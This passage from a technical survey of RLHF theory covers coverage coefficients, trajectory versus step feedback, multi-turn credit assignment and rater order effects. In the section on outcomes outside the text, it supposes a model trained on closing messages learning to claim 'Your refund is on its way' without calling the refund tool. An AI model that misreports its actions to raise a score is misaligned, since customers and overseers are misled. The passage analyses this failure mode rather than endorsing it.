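Xie and colleagues pointed out in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that the last prefix and the last token together identify the whole response. C is therefore at least as large as C′, and it is never larger, so the two are equal. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their analysis of DPO, writing that for token-level language models the state-action coefficient "essentially reduces" to the trajectory one. They expect larger gains in settings such as robotics, where different paths lead to the same state.

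In the two-letter example, suppose the data contain random strings, with both letters equally likely, and the new policy always writes ab followed only by a's. The coefficients below follow directly from the definition of C and show the size of the difference.

| State | Is the score Markovian? | 3 letters | 20 letters | 100 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prefix | yes | 8 | 1,048,576 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
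| Previous letter | no | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| State of the four-state reward machine | yes | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A policy that always writes the same string of H letters has a coverage coefficient of 2^H on prefixes and at most 4 on pairs of previous and current letter. But using the previous letter as the state wrongly assumes that the reward is Markovian in that state. The reward machine's states give both a Markovian reward and good coverage, so Jia and colleagues' theorem is useful there. However, the learner would have to know the machine, and nobody has one for helpfulness.

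The combination lock has the same problem. If the state is the position of the dial, random data have a coefficient of A, but the theorem doesn't apply because the reward for a complete code is not a sum of rewards for separate positions. If the state is the digits so far, the theorem applies, but the coefficient is A^H, so its guarantee needs exponentially many episodes, in agreement with Kausik and colleagues.

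Clicks would not help much with a fixed dataset either. Among 1,000 random attempts at a six-digit lock with ten options per digit, about 100 have the first digit right, ten have the first two and one has the first three, so the data almost never include clicks for the later digits. A learner that hears the clicks from each attempt before choosing the next needs at most 60 attempts. The claim that totals are nearly as good as step rewards therefore holds on the prefix tree, but mainly because both kinds of fixed data can be useless there.

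The two versions of the lock differ in whether they give partial credit, as well as in when feedback arrives. If the easy lock made no sound but displayed the total number of clicks after each attempt, a learner could still settle one digit at a time by changing the next digit until the total rose. The other version is hard because a nearly correct code earns nothing. A sequence-level score can therefore be quite informative if it gives partial credit.

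Text is easier than the general problem in one respect, because a language model's next state is just the old text plus the new token and doesn't have to be learned. Many other learners must also discover how actions change the state, and most of the improvement that Kausik and colleagues' first algorithms offer over using whole histories is in learning these transitions. When the transitions are known, the algorithms' regret bound keeps essentially only the terms for learning the reward, and for the lock those terms are still exponential.

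### Earlier results on feedback once per episode

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies learners that see which states and actions they visited but only the sum of the rewards. Each episode gives one noisy linear equation in the unknown step rewards, which can be estimated by least squares. When the transitions are known, the problem is a linear bandit, in which the expected payoff is a weighted sum of known quantities. With S states, A actions and K episodes of length H, the paper's best regret bound is of order S · A · H · √K.

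The bound is polynomial in the number of states, so it is of little use on a prefix tree, where that number grows exponentially with sequence length. Efroni and colleagues also note that plain REINFORCE, which does not estimate the step rewards, can need exponentially many samples when good behaviour is hard to find.

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, dropped the assumption of a Markovian reward. Their learner gets a single 1 or 0 after each episode τ, with

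P(success) = σ( w · φ(τ) ).

Here φ(τ) is a known list of d features of the whole episode, and w is an unknown list of weights. The features can depend on history in any way. In the two-letter example, one feature for "opens with a and has a later b", plus a constant, is enough for strings of any length. Chatterji and colleagues prove a regret bound that is polynomial in d and in the sizes of the state and action sets. So a reward that depends on the entire history can still be learned from relatively little data if a short list of the right features is already known. If every string needs its own feature, d grows exponentially with string length and this advantage disappears.

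Their bound also contains a factor for the steepness of the logistic curve. When a total is high, success is almost certain, so a small improvement barely changes the label. At a total of 10, the curve is more than 4,000 times flatter than at a total of 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that this helps to explain. It divided episodes into segments, with feedback after each, and found that more segments reduced regret exponentially when the feedback was yes-or-no but made little difference when it was a numerical sum. The flattening affects comparisons between responses less, because the Bradley–Terry model depends on the gap between two scores, which can be small even if both are high.

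### Recent lower bounds

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated how much data a learner needs when it sees only the sum of an episode's Markovian step rewards. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the data have good coverage, finding a policy whose return is within ε of the best takes on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps per episode. No algorithm can improve on that rate in the worst case. When the learner sees each step's reward, the known lower bound is H³/ε².

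The extra factor of H is large for long episodes, but an episode with step rewards carries H labels instead of one, so if people supply the labels, the worst-case number of labels is about the same. The bound also allows very noisy labels, which can take any value from 0 to H as long as they are right on average. A trained reward model adds no such noise, so the extra factor applies to the stage that learns from human judgements. Ren and Xie show that comparisons can replace numerical totals without changing the main dependence on episode length, apart from constants that depend on the preference model.

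Their results are much worse when the outcome is not a sum. Suppose each step either succeeds or fails, and the episode scores 1 only if every step succeeds. With H steps per episode, a learner needs at least 2^(H−2) episodes to guarantee an expected loss below 1/8, even if transitions are known and deterministic and the state-action coefficient is at most 2. For 20 steps, that is 262,144 episodes. This is the combination lock again, with the position as the state. Good coverage of individual steps does not help, because almost every episode in the data scores 0.

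To separate such cases from easier ones, Ren and Xie define a coefficient κ. It compares how much two candidate rewards differ at individual steps with how much they differ in their outcomes:

κ = the largest value, over pairs of candidates, of (average squared difference in step rewards, summed over steps) / (average squared difference in outcomes).

A large κ means that very different step rewards can produce nearly identical data. For two candidates that disagree about one step of a 20-step, all-or-nothing task, the ratio is 524,288 with random data. If each mistake instead multiplied the score by 0.9, the ratio would be 6.7. Ren and Xie prove that learning takes polynomially many episodes if κ is moderate, the rule for combining rewards has a suitable step-by-step form, and a second coefficient, for information lost while computing values, is also moderate. κ also depends on the list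 of candidates. Potential shaping changes step rewards without changing their sum, so κ would be infinite even for ordinary sums if the list included shaped copies of the same reward.

These results all concern fixed data, whereas Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner collect its own. They replace concentrability with coverability, the smallest concentrability coefficient that any single data distribution could achieve against all policies at once. Their algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to coverability and to H³/ε². On an unrestricted prefix tree, however, coverability is A^H, because no distribution can give every response a high probability.

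Chen and colleagues also prove that learning from outcomes alone can require exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards, even when each episode has only two steps. The length of a response is therefore not the only source of difficulty. In their example, the transitions are known and the reward depends on d unknown numbers. Learning is possible in roughly d²/ε² episodes with step rewards, but requires a number exponential in d with outcomes alone.

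RLHF usually trains the reward model first and the policy second. Chen and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, a learner that separates these stages while exploring can get stuck collecting data that never correct the reward model. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward and the value function together.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes a more specific prediction for models that check chains of reasoning. If a chain has n steps and none is redundant, training on outcome labels should require about n / ln n times as many examples as training on step labels. For 20 steps the predicted ratio is 6.7, and the ratio observed on the MATH benchmark was 4.8. But the formula has a correction term of unspecified size. One plausible value lowers the prediction to 4.9 and other values give different answers, so the comparison is a weak test.

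### Step labels and outcome labels in experiments

The best-known early evidence for step labels comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of model-written solutions to mathematics problems. When used to select from many solutions to each problem, a reward model trained on step labels picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a model trained on final answers. The two models were trained on different sets of solutions, but step labels also did better in a smaller, better controlled comparison.

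More recent work has weakened the case for collecting such labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to check solutions in writing. The model reasons about a solution, marks each step as right or wrong, and then gives a verdict on the final answer. It receives a reward of 1 if that verdict is right and 0 otherwise. Training provides no labels for the step marks, but GRPO reinforces all the text that led to a correct verdict.

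They used only 3,200 labelled solutions. The table gives average F1 scores on ProcessBench, the test of finding mistakes that Nikulkov also used.

| Model | Training labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | none | 63.8 |
| Same, with ImplicitPRM | 3,200 outcomes | 26.7 |
| Same, with ImplicitPRM | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 |
| Same, with SCAN | step labels estimated by sampling | 61.7 |
| Same, with Fan and colleagues' method | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
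| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with Fan and colleagues' method | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | human step labels | 56.5 |

The last row uses an older model and a different kind of output, so it does not show that outcome labels are better than human step labels. The comparison with ImplicitPRM, which derives step scores from log-probabilities, is more informative because it uses the same base model and the same number of outcome labels, yet the results differ by 51 points. This fits Jia and colleagues' suggestion that gaps between outcome and step supervision may come from the algorithm rather than from a lack of information. In Nikulkov's experiments, a scalar model trained on outcomes fell far behind the best step-trained model of similar size, but outcome labels can teach a model to find mistakes if it can reason about the steps before giving a verdict.

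The instruct model already had most of that ability, since it scored 63.8 without any training on this task. The method strengthens this ability, which is a very different problem from learning step rewards from scratch.

Fan and colleagues' information-theoretic explanation is less convincing. They prove that if an accurate verdict requires the reasoning, and the correctness of the steps determines the outcome, then the reasoning must contain some information about the steps. Suppose the verdict would be a coin flip without reasoning and is wrong 10% of the time with it. The theorem then guarantees about half a bit. A right-or-wrong verdict contains at most one bit, whereas finding the first mistake among ten steps, or that there is none, can take about 3.5 bits. Reasoning that detected a mistake without locating it would satisfy the guarantee.

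The gains were smaller for agents that use tools. Across three models, accuracy at locating the first error rose from 42.5% to 45.0%, from 43.7% to 49.1% and from 41.5% to 46.0%. One model got worse on one set of questions. An agent can recover from a bad step or fail after a series of reasonable ones, so the outcome is less reliable evidence about each step.

### What keeps practice away from the worst case

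RLHF does not start from random strings, and its target does not have to write one particular response. The closed form for the best model under the KL penalty makes this precise. If the data come from the reference model ρ, the ratio that defines concentrability is

q(y | x) / ρ(y | x) = exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Let p be the probability that ρ generates a response with the highest possible score. Those responses alone contribute p · exp( highest score / β ) to Z(x), so the ratio is at most 1/p.

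For the two-letter score with strings of 20 letters, almost half of all random strings are good, so the coefficient is at most about 2. The coefficient was over a million for the policy that always writes ab followed by a's. The best model under the penalty avoids this because it fixes only the choices that affect the score. In the combination lock, a random model produces the code with probability 1/A^H, so the bound is A^H. If a pretrained model gives a top-scoring answer one time in 100, the bound is 100, however long the answer is. With finely graded scores, one can count all responses within β of the top score, and the bound becomes e/p, where p is the probability that the pretrained model gives such a response.

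In their analysis of DPO, Jia and colleagues assume that the trained model stays close to the reference model ρ, with a limit on the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities. Such a limit is weak if β is small. With scores between 0 and 1 and β at 0.05, the closed form alone allows ratios up to e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. In practice the ratios are smaller because the reference model often does well already. None of this protects against errors in the reward model, which may give its highest scores to strange responses that ρ almost never produces.

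Pretraining also supplies features. A standard reward model scores a response as w·h plus a constant, where h is the last-token vector. If h were fixed and good enough, the score would have the form that Chatterji and colleagues assume, and the number of weights to learn would no longer depend on the response's length. In practice, training changes h along with w. Their theorem also can't explain the amounts of data that developers actually use. With 4,096 features, the part of the bound that concerns the reward becomes informative only after about 10²⁵ episodes, even ignoring constants, whereas Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts.

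Unlike most control problems, text generation also lets a program return to any prefix and generate new continuations. Sampling these continuations gives an estimate of a policy's advantage function, which is the change in expected return from taking an action. Jia and colleagues prove that using any policy's advantage function as the step reward gives the same best policy as the original reward. Using expected returns themselves can favour the wrong policy, because they are added up across steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that robots generally can't use this sampling method, because nobody can reset a robot and its surroundings to an earlier state at will.

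Returning to a prefix is useful only if some continuations succeed. With a six-digit lock and random continuations, a correct first digit leads to success once in 100,000 attempts, so a few samples would not distinguish it from a wrong one. If the model instead got each later digit right 90% of the time, a correct first digit would lead to success 59% of the time, and a few samples would be enough to tell the two apart.

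## Conversations, tool use and raters with memory

The prefix works as the state when it contains everything that affects the score. It can fail if the reward model reads only part of a conversation, if the outcome depends on a tool or a user as well as the model's own words, or if a rater's judgment of one item depends on the items before it.

### Reading part of a conversation

Suppose each letter in the two-letter example is a turn in a conversation, and the reward model reads only the last two turns. It then receives the same input for aab and bab, which score 1 and 0. The same is true of aba and bba, and of abb and bbb. If all eight conversations are equally common in the training data, its best prediction is 0.5 for any conversation with a b in the last two turns and 0 for the others. A language model trained on these predictions learns to give an instruction (b) in at least one of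 the last two turns, but it gets no extra reward for opening with a caveat (a). If it still opens with each letter half the time, half of its conversations score 0.

The remedy is to give the reward model the whole conversation, which costs more computation but needs no new theory.

Judging a turn too early causes problems even if the reward model reads everything up to that turn. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, give the example of a user whose question lacks a necessary detail. Asking for the detail may be better than answering immediately, but a rater who reads only the two candidate replies can't know how the user will respond or what the chatbot will do next. The rater is in effect guessing the value of a prefix without knowing which policy will continue it. Lang and colleagues therefore ask for preferences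 between complete conversations.

### Outcomes outside the text

In a conversation, the model does not control the user messages or tool outputs that follow its replies. The transcript can still serve as the state, but the same reply can now lead to many different next states.

Some facts never reach the transcript at all. A refund tool might report success and then fail, so that the customer's money never arrives. Write τ for the transcript and z for the hidden facts. The expected reward for a given transcript is

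r̄(τ) = E[ r(τ, z) | τ ].

r̄ depends only on the transcript, so training on real outcomes is the same on average as training on r̄, but noisier. If the transcript includes every action and every tool output, r̄ also stays the same when the language model changes, because the model chooses its actions based only on the transcript and its choices add no information about z.

That argument fails if the reward model reads only the closing message. "Your refund is on its way" may be true almost every time the original model writes it. But if training reinforces the sentence because it raises the score, the model may start writing it without calling the tool, and the old estimate of how often it is true will be wrong. A reward model that reads the full log can at least check whether the tool was called.

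Random replies also break the link between DPO's token rewards and the score, which holds when actions have fixed results. Let V(s) be the highest expected return from s after the KL penalty, and let Q(s, y) be the average of V over the user's possible answers to reply y, or the final score if y ends the conversation. For the best model, adding up the log-ratios over the turns h = 1, …, H gives

Σₕ β log( π(yₕ | sₕ) / ρ(yₕ | sₕ) ) = r − V(s₁) − Σₕ [ V(sₕ₊₁) − Q(sₕ, yₕ) ],

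where the last sum leaves out the final turn. Each of its terms measures how much better or worse the user's answer was than expected. DPO leaves these terms out, so it treats a cooperative user as evidence of a good reply. For instance, the model might ask the same question in two conversations, and one user might answer helpfully while the other gives up. The first conversation wins, although the model's question was no better.

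### From whole conversations to single turns

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, remove this luck by averaging. Their method, REFUEL, repeats four steps.

1. The model converses with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. It writes two replies, y and y′, to the same history s, and continues both conversations to the end.
3. A reward model scores the two complete conversations, giving r and r′.
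4. Training adjusts the new model π so that its changes from the old model μ match the difference in score. It minimises the square of

(1/η) · [ log( π(y | s) / μ(y | s) ) − log( π(y′ | s) / μ(y′ | s) ) ] − (r − r′),

where η sets the size of the update.

Each final score is an unbiased estimate of the expected score after that reply, and minimising squared error fits the model to the average. Suppose a clarifying question leads to a score of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while a direct answer always leads to 0.3. The observed differences, the question's score minus the direct answer's, are 0.7 and −0.3. The model learns their average, 0.2, and so favours the question without needing a separate value network.

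Gao and colleagues tested this on conversations of up to five turns. They trained Llama-3-8B, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model playing the user. GPT-4 compared the trained models' conversations with those of the original model on 500 test prompts. The table gives win rates for four methods that use the same kind of loss.

| Turns trained | Source of the earlier turns | Win rate at turn 1 | Win rate at turn 5 | Average over five turns |
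|---|---|---|---|---|
| last only | dataset | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| last only | the model's own conversations | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| any turn | dataset | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| any turn (REFUEL) | the model's own conversations | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Training on the model's own conversations and training every turn each add two to three points to the average. With 500 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the differences in the averages are only suggestive. The ten-point gap at turn 5 between the first and last rows is harder to attribute to chance. A model trained only on histories from a dataset gets little training in continuing from its own earlier replies, and by the fifth turn the conversation contains four of them.

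In a second test, the users' questions came from a fixed list and did not depend on the model's replies. On one of the two datasets, training any turn on the dataset's histories had a win rate of 34.4%, compared with 70.4% for training only the last turn and 79.6% for REFUEL. So training every turn helps reliably only if the histories also come from the model.

Lang and colleagues derive turn-level signals from comparisons, without any scores. A preference model takes two finished conversations and gives the probability that the first is better. The value of a reply is the probability that the conversation it leads to will beat a new one generated from the start by the same language model, minus a KL penalty.

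Suppose the letters are turns again, the model picks a or b with equal probability, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Ignoring the penalty, opening with a has a value of 0.59 and opening with b has a value of 0.41. After an opening a, the values are 0.64 for b and 0.53 for another a. So comparisons of whole conversations show which turns helped, as long as a policy is available to complete the conversations.

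The method, MTPO, raises the probability of replies with high values, then recalculates the values with the updated model and repeats. Lang and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states, it converges to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, after allowing for the KL penalty. This goal makes sense even if preferences are circular and no score can represent them.

In the main experiment, one small language model played a teacher and another played a student with a preferred way of learning. Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences and judged the results. One baseline used ordinary RLHF on single replies, which the judge rated by estimating each reply's effect on the whole conversation. With 770-million-parameter models, RLHF on whole conversations beat this baseline in 54.8% of comparisons. A variant of MTPO won 72.3% of comparisons against the same baseline and 71.2%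 against RLHF on whole conversations. Most of the gain therefore came from replacing the fixed score with repeated comparisons against the current model, and much less from switching to whole conversations.

In another baseline, the judge could read how the conversation ended after each candidate reply. The resulting model won only 48.5% of comparisons with the model trained on judgements of isolated replies, even though seeing the ending should have solved the problem of judging too early. Lang and colleagues suggest that judgements based on endings go out of date as the policy changes, which fits Gao and colleagues' results on histories. Both studies used AI models as the users and judges, so neither shows how people would react.

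### Credit for turns in tool use

Later work applies similar ideas to agents that search, write code or operate websites. A final check on the task may come after dozens of tool calls, and it does not show which ones helped. *TRACE* (2026) divides an agent's transcript at the tool calls and assigns credit to each stretch between them, since each call changes the information available to the agent. Turn-PPO, described in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), treats a complete response and the feedback it receives as one step. A 20-turn task then has 20 steps instead of thousands of token-level ones.

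The same survey describes SWEET-RL, which trains a value model on information that the agent lacks. The average update stays correct if the value model serves only as a baseline and the hidden facts were settled before the agent chose its reply, since the agent's probabilities do not depend on those facts. The extra information can remove noise. For example, if a database never contained the requested record, the value model can predict failure from the start, and the failure then does not count against the agent's searches.

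GiGPO groups steps that start from the same state in different attempts, such as the same web page, and compares their outcomes, according to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026). This comparison isn't possible when only one attempt reaches a page. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) therefore also compares steps from similar states, giving more weight to closer states.

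Grouping by page discards history. A checkout page may look the same whether or not the agent has verified the customer's budget, even though the chances of success differ. But the group average is mainly a baseline, so a poor grouping mostly adds noise.

Other methods add feedback for individual turns. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes MT-GRPO, which gives early turns credit both for their own quality, such as how good a search was, and for the final outcome. TARL, another method in the 2026 survey, has a language model judge each turn, and it outperformed strong baselines on τ-bench, a test of tool-using agents. Extra rewards can change which behaviour is best, whereas redistributing the final score does not. For example, an agent rewarded for every good search may keep searching after it has found the answer. When the task follows a fixed procedure,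 a reward machine can define such rewards more precisely.

*VETTA* (2026) estimates turn and token values at the same time. The turn's value sets the overall weight of a response, and the token values adjust the weight within it. The paper reports better agent performance. But as *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* points out, researchers still mostly measure whether the whole task succeeded, which is weak evidence that a method credited the right turns.

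### Which of a rater's reactions the prefix can hold

Kausik and colleagues treat a rater's mood as a hidden internal state. If the text τ alone determines the mood, then the mood is a function g(τ), and the reward r(τ, g(τ)) is also a function of the text. Anyone who reads the same words then has the same reaction, so the prefix contains all the information needed to predict it.

Now suppose the mood u varies at random from one judgement to the next. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write the resulting preference as an average over moods,

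p̄(y preferred to y′ | x) = E[ σ( r(x, y | u) − r(x, y′ | u) ) ].

A reward model can learn a rater's average verdict across moods, because that average depends only on the text, but it can't predict individual verdicts, which also depend on a mood the text doesn't contain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk liken moods that vary around a stable preference to ordinary label noise, whose effect shrinks with more data.

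Random changes in a rater's mood affect what the reward model learns, as well as the noise in the estimate. Suppose the gap between two replies is 4 in one mood and 0 in another, and both moods are equally common. The average gap is 2, but the better reply wins 74% of comparisons, which corresponds to a fitted gap of only 1.05. More data would not bring the fitted gap up to 2. A mood that raises or lowers both scores equally has no effect, since it cancels in the difference.

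If carry-over between items leads a rater to judge the same pair differently after a terrible pair than after an excellent one, no function of the pair's text can match both judgments. Adding the rater's whole session to the state would make the reward Markovian again, but this would not help the language model. Its users have not seen the rater's earlier items, so the model needs a score that does not depend on those items.

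The best remedy is to give each rater the items in a different random order, so that carry-over from earlier items becomes random noise. If all raters see the same order, they may all make the same error, and hiring more of them won't remove it.

Random order does not help if most raters are in the same unusual state for the whole project. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful work could lead raters to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional validation. In one of their examples, which uses invented figures, strained raters make a fifth of the judgements and choose one of two otherwise equal replies 65% of the time. That reply then wins 53% of comparisons overall, which gives a fitted reward gap of 0.12. With β at 0.05, the optimal policy's odds of writing it rather than the other reply rise elevenfold. Nobody has measured the effect in real RLHF data.

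### Measured order effects

Lambert's list of open questions about RLHF data includes how repetitive labelling affects preferences. The measurements of carry-over from one answer to the next come from other rating tasks. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) tested whether a worker's previous answer helps to predict the next one after accounting for the correct answer.

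When workers rated machine translations on a 100-point scale, reliable workers scored a sentence 0.03 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in their previous score, compared with 0.19 for workers who had failed quality checks. Among reliable workers, the effect fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third, which suggests that they were still settling on a scale at the start.

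When workers chose which of two events happened first, the effect was larger and in the opposite direction. Among workers who did not give the same answer every time, the odds of choosing an answer were about 40% lower if the worker had just chosen it. This task is closer in form to an RLHF comparison, although its questions have correct answers.

Mathur and colleagues also found that translations scored higher after a good translation than after a bad one. The gap was 0.18 standard deviations with one worker and 0.12 with the average of 15. It persisted after averaging because all the workers in a batch saw the same order. The comparison did not control for quality, so part of the gap may come from which sentences happened to follow which, but it still illustrates why each worker should have a separate order.

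Fatigue may also build up over weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and the trend was clear for two of the three. The authors interpret this as a sign of fatigue, but three people are too few to show how common it is.

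Studies of preference data have measured other kinds of inconsistency. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reported a 5.1-percentage-point advantage for the response shown second within a pair, possibly because stronger models wrote more of the second responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. This rate could arise without carry-over. Ignoring ties, someone who picks their favourite 80% of the time, independently each time, will repeat their earlier choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

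*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100. The text can't explain such differences, but the data don't show whether earlier items, inattention or something else caused them. Most RLHF datasets contain no repeated items, so this check is usually impossible.

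In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half of raters gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Excluding inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. Part of this pattern may arise simply because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

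AI judges can also have memory if a developer leaves earlier verdicts in their input. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies how an earlier score in the context affects a new one. This is easier to fix in AI judges than in people, because a developer can start each judgement with a fresh context.

### Scores with several levels

Instead of comparing two conversations, a rater can give each one a grade. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, model such grades for whole episodes. With K levels, numbered from 0 to K − 1, the probability of grade i for episode τ is

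P(i | τ) = exp( wᵢ · φ(τ) ) / Σⱼ exp( wⱼ · φ(τ) ).

This extends the logistic model of Chatterji and colleagues, using the same kind of known features φ(τ) but separate unknown weights wᵢ for each grade. The reward is the expected grade. With more grades, each rating can carry more information, up to 2.6 bits for six grades compared with one bit for a yes-or-no label.

The learner fits the weights to past grades, adds a bonus for uncertainty and looks for the policy with the highest resulting score. Elahi and colleagues prove that its total regret over N episodes grows roughly as √N when the transitions are known. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the permitted size of the weights, so they used a much smaller bonus in their experiments.

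They tested the method on an 8 × 8 grid where an agent had to collect three coins and reach a goal within 50 steps. The features included which coins the agent had collected, so the grade depended on the route as well as the final square. Over 6,000 episodes with simulated grades, the agent learned the task whether the grades had four levels or six. Replacing some of the grades with random ones slowed learning.

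For simplicity, the search covered only policies that choose each move based on the current square alone, so the agent has the same handicap as one in the Key task that sees only its position.

The model assumes that a grade depends only on the episode and independent noise, so it does not account for the effect of earlier episodes on the rater. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), people rated five items in all 120 possible orders. Their scores for good and bad items were closer together at the start of a sequence than at the end, perhaps because raters were saving extreme scores for later items. The same conversation could therefore get a different grade early in a session than late in one. Comparisons avoid part of this problem, because a rater who becomes stricter with both responses can still prefer the same one.
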